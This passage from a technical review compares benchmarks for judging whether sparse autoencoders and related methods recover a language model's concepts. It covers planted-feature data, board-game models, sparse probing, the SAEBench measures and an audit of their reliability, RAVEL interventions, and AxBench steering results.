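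Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. Top-k came first again, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 when it kept 20 features and 0.83 when it kept 100. Matryoshka SAEs came last, with 0.31 and 0.38. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison, which did not include plain top-k, Matryoshka SAEs had come first.

Differences in method may explain the reversal. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own experiment, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adjusted the training of Matryoshka SAEs to reduce the number of features that almost never switch on. The two teams also scored SAEs differently, since Korznikov and colleagues let several planted features share the same extracted feature. Even when the right answer is known, a ranking of SAE types still depends on how well each team trains them.

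### Chess and Othello

A trained network may organize its activations in ways that nobody thought to plant in artificial ones. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses small language models trained on board games. The models' activations are real, and the right answers follow from the rules of the game.

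One model learned from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. Both received only the moves, as text. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be hard without some record of where the pieces are.

The answer key for chess lists 768 properties such as "there is a white knight on f3", one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 types of piece. The key for Othello lists 128. Karvonen and colleagues also listed strategic properties in chess, such as whether a piece is pinned. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways.

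Coverage measures how well individual extracted features detect each property. For each property, the tester finds the feature with the highest F1 score, trying several thresholds for when a feature counts as on, and then averages these scores across properties. Unlike the Hungarian algorithm, this method can match one feature to several properties.

Board reconstruction measures how well the features together reveal the position. Using 1,000 games, the tester records a feature as a sign of a property if the property is present at least 95% of the time when the feature is on. On another 1,000 games, the tester predicts that a property is present whenever at least one of its signs is on, and calculates the F1 score for the whole board.

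Coverage and reconstruction can differ a lot. Suppose a feature is on only when there is a knight on f3 and a bishop on c4, and a quarter of the boards with a knight on f3 also have a bishop on c4. As a detector of the knight, the feature has no false positives but misses three-quarters of the cases, so its F1 is 0.4. Four such features, each on for a different quarter of the boards with a knight on f3, would still give a coverage of only 0.4 for the knight, but together they would reconstruct it perfectly.

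The table shows the best scores for the positions of the pieces.

| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The top row gives a baseline score for SAEs on a model that has learned nothing. The SAEs on the trained models did far better, so they had captured structure that the models learned from the games. But their coverage was only about half that of the probes. The SAE features contained much of the information about the board, though often not as one feature per piece and square. These SAEs would therefore look worse on a benchmark that reported only coverage than on one that reported only reconstruction.

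SAEs with 8,192 features also scored better than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on older measures, namely sparsity and how well the model predicted moves from the rebuilt activations. Karvonen and colleagues also used the scores to support a new training method, p-annealing, which later produced the SAEs that came closest to ConCA.

The rules determine where the pieces are, but not how the model represents them. As in the earlier probing of an Othello model, the features tend to track "my king" rather than "the white king", so Karvonen and colleagues used only positions in which white is about to move, where the two coincide. They also chose the list of properties themselves and acknowledge that it may leave out important concepts. An SAE could score poorly because it describes the board in a different but equally sensible way.

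### Supervised dictionaries

A test can use a language model trained on ordinary text if it is limited to one simple type of sentence. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "Anna and Tom cleared the table, and Tom handed a plate to". The right answer is "Anna", the name that appears only once.

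In sentences this uniform, a researcher can label what matters for the answer, such as the two names and their order. The researcher can then use these labels to compute a supervised dictionary, which is a set of directions for the known concepts. A simple way to get the direction for "the first name is Anna" is to average the activations over the sentences where this is true and subtract the average over all sentences. Researchers can then evaluate SAEs by comparing them with the supervised dictionary.

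Makelov and colleagues compared the SAE's features with the supervised dictionary's on how well each set approximates the model's computation, how well people can interpret it and how well it lets them control the model's answers. An SAE could therefore do well without having the same features as the supervised dictionary. For example, an SAE that split "Einstein" into three features could do as well as one with a single "Einstein" feature, if its features were just as useful.

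In the 2024 version of the paper, the SAEs had interpretable features for the task but gave less control over the model than the supervised dictionary. They sometimes had no feature for a concept that affected the model's answer, because another concept had a slightly larger magnitude. They also sometimes split a concept with two values into many features that were harder to interpret.

A later version of the paper reports that newer SAE designs, including top-k, are competitive with the supervised dictionary in separating the concepts and controlling the model. So at least on this task, the weak control was a fault of particular SAE designs, not of SAEs in general.

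A supervised dictionary contains only the concepts that the researchers thought to label, so it is an incomplete answer key. If it gives good control, those concepts are sufficient for the task, but another set might work just as well. Researchers must also know in advance what a task involves, which is feasible for choosing between two names but not for most of what people write.

### The assumption that concepts are directions

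SynthSAEBench builds every activation as a sum of fixed directions, so it assumes the linear representation hypothesis. This hypothesis is at best partly true of language models, since some represent the days of the week as a circle. A method that finds the planted directions may therefore fail on concepts with another shape.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that the benchmark is a minimum requirement. SAEs are designed for sums of directions, so an SAE that fails on data consisting only of such sums is unlikely to work on a real model. They present the benchmark as a complement to tests on language models. They add that nonlinearity in language models is a popular excuse for SAEs' poor results there, but it can't explain the mistakes SAEs make on the benchmark, where the data are linear.

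This is a good answer for failures, provided that the planted data are no harder than real activations in other ways. Korznikov and colleagues say that a more realistic version of their test could only be harder, because real features are correlated. But their test also has unusually many features active at once for its number of dimensions. When 20 random directions are active in 100 dimensions, interference from the others typically shifts the projection onto any one of them by about 45% of a feature's usual strength. In SynthSAEBench the figure is about 20%, and with 34 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B it would be about 12%. These are our rough estimates, and real features need not point in random directions. Still, an SAE that fails in 100 dimensions might succeed in a real model.

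Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that nobody knows the right settings for the number of features, their correlations, their hierarchy or their overlap, but they did check whether the results depend on these choices. Matryoshka SAEs generally remained the best at recovering features, and Matching Pursuit SAEs at reconstruction. When they made each feature's strength vary widely, however, the standard SAE had the best cosine score.

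The other argument for the benchmark is that it reproduces patterns already known from language models. On the benchmark, as in language models, Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of feature quality but reconstruct poorly, and Matching Pursuit SAEs do the reverse. Probes also outperform SAEs in both settings, and batch top-k and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well. These matches make it more plausible that the benchmark captures something relevant. They are weaker evidence that language models are built the same way, because quite different data might produce the same ranking of SAE types.

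Planted data can favor a method that shares its assumptions. SynthSAEBench uses zero for an absent feature, as SAEs do, whereas in ConCA's theory zero stands for a concept that is certainly present. Comparing SAEs and ConCA fairly on planted data would require at least two datasets, one built on each theory. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suggest building artificial data under several hypotheses about how models represent concepts, but their purpose is to see on which data SAEs behave most as they do on real models.

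### Features without meanings

A planted feature in SynthSAEBench has a direction, a frequency and perhaps a place in a hierarchy, but it has no meaning. "Dog" and "animal" only illustrate how the hierarchy works. The activations don't come from text, so a tester can't ask whether a feature stands for the past tense or for the style of news reports. For the same reason, Chanin could not use the benchmark to check tests based on verbal descriptions of features.

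Chanin tried to imitate human concepts by combining planted features. For example, "starts with the letter L" might be present whenever a feature for capital L or a feature for lowercase L is on. This is a sensible way to allow for concepts that don't correspond to a single feature, but any such combination is a guess, because nobody knows how a language model's features make up the concepts people use.

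The concepts in board games are meaningful, and the moves determine whether there is a knight on f3. Ordinary English has no rules that determine whether the sheep in "In those days the sheep" is singular or plural, or whether a waiter who brings every course within minutes is giving good service. It also has no list of properties like the 768 for chess. The sentences about Anna and Tom are English, but they work as a test because their fixed pattern leaves out nearly everything that makes concepts in ordinary text hard to define.

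## Labelled text collections and the reliability of their scores

People have already labelled large amounts of ordinary text. Customers give stars to the products they review, newspapers file articles under topics, and linguists have marked thousands of sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Researchers can treat these labels as ground truth and check extracted features against them. The texts are longer and far more varied than the word pairs in ConCA's evaluation.

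### Sparse probing

Sparse probing measures how well one extracted feature, or a small number k of them, predicts a label. In SAEBench, the test has three steps:

1. The tester runs labelled texts through the language model and the SAE, and averages each feature's value over the tokens of each text.
2. For each feature, the tester compares the average value on texts with the label and on texts without it, and keeps the k features with the largest differences.
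3. A logistic regression, which is a linear probe that outputs a probability, learns to predict the label from these k features alone. The score is its accuracy on texts that it did not see in training.

SAEBench uses 35 yes-or-no questions in this way. They cover the profession in a biography, the product and sentiment of an Amazon review, the language of a text, the programming language of a piece of code, and the topic of a news story.

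The number of features the probe uses, k, affects what the score can detect. Suppose an SAE has only two features, the sum and the difference of tense and number, with each concept coded as +1 or −1 and all four combinations equally common. With k = 1, the best cut-off on the sum identifies the tense in 75% of texts. With k = 2, the probe can add the two features and identify the tense every time, so the score no longer shows that the SAE has mixed the concepts. Karvonen and colleagues report results for one, two and five features but concentrate on those for one.

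Chance matches affect sparse probing less than they affect the matched correlation, because the tester selects features on one set of texts and scores them on another. But sparse probing, like any test with on/off labels, can't check ConCA's log-probabilities.

### The 113 datasets

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues assembled a much larger collection of 113 datasets, each with one yes-or-no question. Some questions are about facts, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or a place is in Manhattan, and others are about whether a tweet expresses worry, one sentence follows from another, or a headline appeared on the front page. The texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens. Judging by their names, 21 of the datasets test for a two-word phrase such as "living room", and none is about tense or grammatical number. The collection covers much that ConCA's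 27 relations leave out, but does not replace them.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with the practical task of building a good detector for each label. They trained probes on 16 or 128 SAE features, selected as in sparse probing but measured at the last token. They compared these probes with five standard methods that work directly on the activations, of which logistic regression was most often the best. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random text with the label above a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

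Someone who needs a detector can try several methods and keep whichever does best on spare data. Kantamneni and colleagues simulated this process with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, SAE probes were selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average AUC on the test texts. The researchers also tried very few examples, very unequal classes, and wrong labels, hoping that SAEs would help under harder conditions. On average, the SAE probes did not help under any of them. On eight datasets whose test texts differed systematically from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

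Bricken and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary probes when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Using these values raised the share of 60 datasets on which SAE probes beat the usual last-token methods from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probes a good way to use all the tokens too.

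This is strong evidence about how useful SAEs are as detectors, but weaker evidence about whether they recover the right concepts. A probe on the full activation can use all the information in it, so it might outperform a few SAE features even if those features were exactly right. Kantamneni and colleagues say that a model's "true" features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probing.

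Liu and colleagues also evaluated ConCA on these datasets. Its advantage with few training examples was not statistically significant, so this test does not confirm the lead ConCA had on word pairs.

### What a label describes

A label describes the text, and the model may divide texts up differently. For example, one SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not activate on the French phrase. Judged by the label, the feature misses half of the concept. But if the model handles the English and French phrases separately, a feature for the English one describes the model accurately, and the labels can't be used to check whether it does.

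Labels can also be wrong. CoLA is a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one feature was active on sentences that looked ungrammatical but that CoLA labelled grammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. On the disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the majority more often than a logistic regression trained on CoLA's labels did. If the majority was right, sparse probing would have counted correct answers from the feature as errors. But the language models may also have made mistakes, since people who checked CoLA earlier disagreed with only 13% of its labels.

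A feature can also predict a label for reasons unrelated to the concept. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one feature distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82 but was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, and the probes read only the last token. Another feature, which responded to strings of numbers, predicted whether a headline dated from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78. Logistic regression on the activations was also sensitive to punctuation in the ChatGPT dataset, so the problem lies in the texts and would affect any method.

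Averaging over 113 datasets limits the influence of any one such error but does not remove it. As with the past-tense feature, the remedy is to use texts in which shortcuts do not predict the label, such as human and ChatGPT texts that all end in the same character.

### SAEBench

SAEBench combines sparse probing with seven other measures. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and a wide range of sparsity levels. All eight measures run automatically, in about two hours per SAE.

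| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts the next token when it uses the SAE's rebuilt activations |
| Sparse probing | How well a few features predict a label |
| Feature absorption | How much of the information about a word's first letter sits in features for something more specific |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict from a verbal description when a feature is active |
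| RAVEL | Whether changing some features alters one fact about a city or a person and leaves the others alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some features removes dangerous biological knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few features makes a biased probe less biased |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one class harms only the probe for that class |

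SCR and TPP were new. Both measure how setting a small group of features to zero affects probes. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this is stricter than steering, because steering a few features can change a model's behaviour even if many others also carry the concept. Setting features to zero removes a concept completely only if the group includes every feature that carries it.

#### Spurious Correlation Removal

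Suppose a tester trains a probe to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The probe can succeed by detecting profession, gender or both. If it relies on gender at all, it will make mistakes on a balanced test set, which also includes female professors and male nurses.

The tester then finds the SAE features most closely associated with gender, sets them to zero, and applies the same probe again without retraining it. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that returns:

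SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

If the biased probe is right 62% of the time, an unbiased one 94%, and the biased one 78% after the chosen features are removed, SCR is (78 − 62)/(94 − 62), or 0.5. The score is high only if those features carry most of the information about gender and little about the profession.

#### Targeted Probe Perturbation

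TPP uses several classes of one kind, such as four professions, and doesn't need two correlated concepts. The tester trains a separate probe for each class, then sets the features that matter most for one class to zero. If zeroing the nurse features lowers the accuracy of the nurse probe by 20 percentage points and that of the other three by 2 points on average, the score for nurses is 0.18. TPP is the average score over all the classes.

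Both measures depend on how many features the tester removes. An SAE that divides gender among 50 features will score badly if the tester removes only 20, even if each of the 50 is easy to understand. Like other tests that rely on probes, neither measure shows whether the model itself uses the features.

#### The results

Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity, although they reconstructed the activations slightly less well than top-k and batch top-k SAEs. Larger SAEs generally reconstructed activations better and had better descriptions. But for most designs other than Matryoshka, the SCR score fell and absorption worsened as the SAE grew.

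Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that reliable labels exist for only a small part of what a language model represents, so tests that use labels examine only a fraction of each SAE's features. They also found that sparse probing scores fell within a narrow range, which made it hard to tell designs apart, but that SCR and absorption showed clear differences, with Matryoshka-type designs ahead by 30–40%.

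### SAEs with random parts

A score is informative only if bad SAEs do badly on it. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training three versions of SAEs with parts fixed at or kept near random values. In the frozen decoder, each feature keeps a random direction, and training determines only when the feature activates. In the frozen encoder, each feature responds to a random direction in the activation, and the SAE learns only a threshold and what the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. In the soft-frozen decoder, each feature's direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at least 0.8.

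In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues say that the partly random SAEs match fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing (the RAVEL measure). However, these scores come from different versions of the partly random SAEs. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. The 0.87 also seems to come from the soft-frozen version, although the main text gives 0.88. The table shows the versions separately, for batch top-k SAEs with 160 active features at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

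| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single version matches the trained SAE on everything. The soft-frozen SAE equals it in causal editing but is clearly worse at probing with five features. The frozen decoder is close to the trained SAE in probing but much worse in causal editing. Across all models, layers and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Three runs per version are too few to show that the SAEs are equally good in the remaining comparisons.

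#### How random is the soft-frozen version?

A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37°, which is a large change in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A direction that starts perpendicular to a concept can turn 37° towards it and reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. The best of 73,728 random directions, the number in these SAEs, would reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept lying within 37° of any starting direction is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out an exact match, but a cosine of 0.6 would still be a good start, since some fully trained SAEs averaged no more than that on planted features.

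With stricter limits of about 26° and 18°, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.71 and then to 0.68, and the probing score stayed at about 0.64. So the good results don't depend on the full 37°. But with no movement, the causal editing score drops to 0.55–0.56. Even a turn of 18° therefore seems to make a large difference, and the soft-frozen SAE is better described as partly trained than as random.

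The fully frozen versions still did surprisingly well at probing. Assuming guessing scores 0.50, the frozen encoder achieved about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, even though each of its features responds to a random direction. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to chance correlations among tens of thousands of features. The frozen encoder was much weaker on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

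An even simpler baseline is an SAE whose only trained parameter is a shared threshold, set to give the usual number of active features. Chanin tested one on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. It scored 0.74 in sparse probing with five features, where a trained SAE scored 0.86, and 0.29 on RAVEL, where the trained SAE scored 0.70. On automated interpretability it scored 0.69 against 0.79, although always answering "not active" would have given roughly 0.71. Its SCR and TPP scores were close to zero. All these measures can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from a random one, but someone who saw only the probing score of 0.74 might well think the SAE had learned something.

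#### SAEs on random language models

Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Kantamneni and colleagues report that these SAEs also had interpretable features. One likely reason is that the text itself has structure. A random network still gives different activations to different words, so an SAE can find a feature for a word or group of words even if the model has learned no concepts.

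An interpretable feature is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned the concept. A more demanding answer key can still distinguish trained models from random ones, as in the chess experiment, where SAEs on the trained model did far better than SAEs on a random one. A labelled text collection falls somewhere between these cases. Labels that are hard to read from the words alone, such as whether one sentence follows from another, should give random models less of an advantage than easy ones, such as whether a text contains "living room".

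### An audit of the scores

Most researchers who use SAEBench want to compare two trained SAEs, which is harder than telling a trained SAE from a random one. In May 2026, Chanin, who had helped create SAEBench, published an audit of six of its measures. One of them, sae-probes, was added after the benchmark was published. It is a form of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues and tunes each probe more carefully. Chanin left out absorption, which he had also helped develop, because it detects one specific fault rather than measuring overall quality.

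The audit consists of three checks:

- **Noise.** Chanin ran every measure five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. From the variation he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be, with one run each, before the difference is reliable.
- **Planted truth.** He trained 35 SAEs on the artificial activations of SynthSAEBench and checked whether those with higher scores had also recovered the planted directions better.
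- **Training.** He saved SAEs at many points during training on Gemma-2-2B. A good measure should rise as training proceeds, and should separate different SAEs by more than it fluctuates from one saved version to the next.

The correlations in the table are rank correlations with the average cosine between extracted and planted directions. The last column is the spread between four different SAEs divided by the fluctuation during training. For plain reconstruction error, this ratio is 14.2.

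| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with planted truth | Spread / fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.004 | not tested separately | 5.4–6.6 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 | 4.2 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 | not possible | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | not possible | 1.8 |
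| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 | 3.5–3.9 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 | 1.5 |
| TPP, 10 features removed | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 | 1.1–1.6 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 | 1.1–1.6 |

#### The two rejected measures

Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. With ten features removed, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is larger than the score itself, so a single comparison shows almost nothing. With 500 removed, TPP correlates with the planted truth, but it correlates more strongly (0.71) when the test uses rare planted features that the SAEs were too small to learn. Chanin included those features as a control, and a sound measure should not correlate with quality on them.

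SCR with ten features removed is less reliable than it looks in the table. When Chanin added an artificial SAE with exactly the right directions and values, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it did. As he removed more features, the correlation between score and quality became negative, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores. The correlation also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when he changed how often the planted features occurred or how much their strength varied.

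Both measures also moved in the wrong direction during training. With 50 or more features removed, TPP fell for all four SAEs as training went on. SCR fell for the two batch top-k SAEs even with ten features removed.

The case against SCR seems strong, mainly because it ranks a perfect SAE below a trained one, which no valid measure of quality should do. The decline in scores during training is less conclusive, because training rewards sparsity as well as reconstruction, and sparsity encourages absorption. An SAE could in principle become worse at isolating concepts while its reconstruction improves.

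With ten features removed, TPP's correlation with the planted truth was between 0.65 and 0.77 on three variants of the artificial data, compared with 0.18 on the standard data when calculated the same way. The correlations on the variants each come from only nine SAEs, some of them deliberately broken, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The noise in TPP is reason enough to avoid it when few features are removed, but the audit does not show that the idea behind it is wrong.

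The rejection of SCR and TPP affects one of SAEBench's main conclusions, because both were among the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. Absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing still support that advantage, as do Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests with planted features. Other results that relied on SCR and TPP may need to be rechecked. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) included both among the five measures it used to evaluate a change in training. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still uses both, although it appeared six months after the audit.

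#### How much the best measure can distinguish

Chanin found sae-probes to be the most reliable measure, which he attributes to its many datasets and better-tuned probes. Its scores rose steadily during training and clearly separated batch top-k SAEs from Matryoshka SAEs.

It was much worse at detecting small differences. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each with three random seeds. With one feature, only 27% of the variation in the sae-probes score came from the setting, and the rest came from the seed and fluctuation during training. With 16 features, a different variant scored highest for each seed. Of the 34 scores he examined, only seven reliably reflected the setting, and four of those measured reconstruction or the number of features in use. The scores' rankings of the four variants were also almost unrelated, with an average correlation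 of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the SAEs that differed more. Similarly, when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on their datasets, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Sparse probing scores also get close to their maximum early. On the artificial data, almost every trained SAE allowed single planted features to be identified with more than 99% accuracy when the probe could use 16 extracted features, even though the SAEs differed widely in how well they had recovered the directions. The check against planted truth was also fairly lenient, because Chanin accepted a measure if it tracked either the average cosine or the F1 score. In this same test, the correlation with F1 was −0.22. Probing fits its own threshold, so it does not penalize a feature for being weakly active on texts where it should be inactive.

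In a further experiment, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE, so that every feature was active on the same texts as before but had another feature's direction. The scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability hardly changed, because these measures use only the features' values, not their directions. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. A researcher who follows Chanin's advice and relies on sae-probes can therefore find out whether a feature tracks a label, but needs another test, not more datasets, to find out whether the feature's direction plays any role in the model.

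## Testing a concept by changing the model's activations

Suppose an extracted feature is high whenever the subject of a sentence is plural. After "The keys on the table", the feature is high and the model prefers "are" to "is". This doesn't show that the feature helps the model choose "are". An earlier layer might compute whether the subject is plural, and that result might affect the feature and the verb separately. The feature would then correlate with the verb without affecting it.

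An intervention can distinguish these cases. The tester keeps the text the same, lowers the feature to the value it has for "The key on the table", and lets the model finish computing. If "is" becomes more probable than "are", the feature affects the verb. The tester should also check that the tense stays the same, because an intervention that damaged half the activation would change the verb too.

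Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate the limits of interventions with a model's refusal of harmful requests. If changing the activations makes the model refuse, the intervention works on the tested prompts, but this doesn't show that the tester has found the mechanism behind refusal or that the intervention would work on new kinds of prompts.

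### Swapping one fact about a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether an intervention changes one attribute and leaves the others unchanged. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with between 563 and 3,552 examples of each. For each city, it includes the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The researchers tested Llama2-7B and generally kept only the prompts it already answered correctly.

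A test of a feature for the continent has three steps:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value.
2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of", replacing the feature's value at "Paris" with the recorded one. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

Because the new value comes from a real text, the tester does not have to guess how much to increase or decrease the feature. The "cause" score is the share of trials in which the target attribute changes as intended. The "isolation" score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The final score is the average of the two.

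On cities and other entities that the methods had not seen in training, a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6% and the best method scored 60.1%. The best method learns a set of directions by training on the swaps, with separate rewards for changing the target and for leaving the rest unchanged. These results are weaker than they look, because an intervention that did nothing would score about 50% by leaving everything unchanged, including the target. Only the four methods trained on such swaps scored higher than that.

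SAEBench's version of RAVEL, on which newer SAEs score about 0.70, learns which SAE features to swap and can select a large number of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran this selection for the country a city is in. It chose 12,900 of about 65,000 features in a standard SAE and 2,828 in a top-k SAE. A good score therefore shows that a large group of features can isolate the country, but not that any one feature stands for it. Being able to select so many features may also help explain why partly random SAEs did so well at causal editing.

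Some attributes were hard to separate with any method. Changing the country tended to change the language, and changing the latitude tended to change the longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the cause lies in the model. But if an intervention makes the model treat Paris as a Japanese city, the model should also predict that Parisians speak Japanese. RAVEL counts this change in language as a failure to isolate the country, so it could penalize a perfect feature for the country. LIBERTy's pairs involved the same choice between changing one property alone and letting its consequences change too.

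### Steering towards a concept

RAVEL needs questions with short, known answers. Many concepts have no such questions, so researchers test them by steering. They change the activations while the model writes freely, then look for the concept in the text.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the first large comparison of this kind. They drew 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models, using a public list of descriptions that a language model had written for SAE features. For every concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that express it, and they added texts that don't. The test set also includes hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money.

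AxBench has two tasks. In detection, a method scores each text for the presence of the concept, and the benchmark reports the AUC. In steering, the model answers everyday instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it includes the concept (c), how well it follows the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

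score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. An answer with any zero scores 0, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "bridge" until the text becomes incoherent. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one on five instructions and reported its score on five others.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
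|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen on labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Prompting means asking the model to include the concept. LoRA retrains the model by training only a small number of added weights. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detecting the concept and steering the model.

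Prompting steered the model better than every method that changes activations. This matters for controlling a model, but it is weak evidence about concept recovery because a prompt doesn't locate anything inside the model. The gap between detection and steering scores is more useful here. Linear probes were among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering. Choosing the SAE feature using labelled texts instead of its description raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. Word counts, which don't use the model at all, reached 0.914 in detection, so a high detection score may require little more than vocabulary.

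Inaccurate feature descriptions may partly explain the SAEs' poor results. If a feature stands for baseball but is described as "summer", steering with it will fail the test. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched each tag to the features that were active most often in posts with that tag, kept the best matches, and chose a steering strength for each. On several of the sites, SAE features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still worse than prompting.

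This is a fair objection to the original comparison, but Jørgensen and Hansen's test was easier. They could discard every tag that had no good feature, while a method tested on AxBench has to steer towards every concept on the benchmark's list. Their result shows that SAEs contain some features that steer well, but not that an SAE will have one for a given concept. They also found that AxBench's judge gave some answers 0 for the concept when they were plainly on topic, so some scores may be too low for every method.

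### Concepts with many values

AxBench treats a concept as present or absent. But a concept like "animal" has many values, such as dog, eagle and salmon, and a single direction may not be able to represent them all. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, September 2026) tests six such concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. It compares ten methods on four models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

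#### From sentences to a region

For each animal, country or other value, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences that end with its name, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt." Appapogu and colleagues removed the final word and recorded the activation just before it. They also withheld some values, such as all birds, to test whether a method could recover a concept from incomplete examples.

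These activations come from just before the model names an animal. A method could therefore recover "the next word is an animal" and miss how the model represents an animal it has already read about. This also makes steering more likely to succeed, because the test scores whether the model names an animal.

Each method turns the activations into a region of activation space. Five of them produce an affine subspace, which is the set of all points

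s = Lq + b

Here b is the average activation for the concept, the columns of L are directions from b, and q sets how far to move along each. With two columns, the region is a plane through b. Appapogu and colleagues tried between 1 and 16 columns. In the affine version of difference in means, the tester averages the activations for each value, subtracts the averages in pairs, and keeps the main directions among the differences. The other affine methods are principal component analysis, factor analysis and two kinds of probe.

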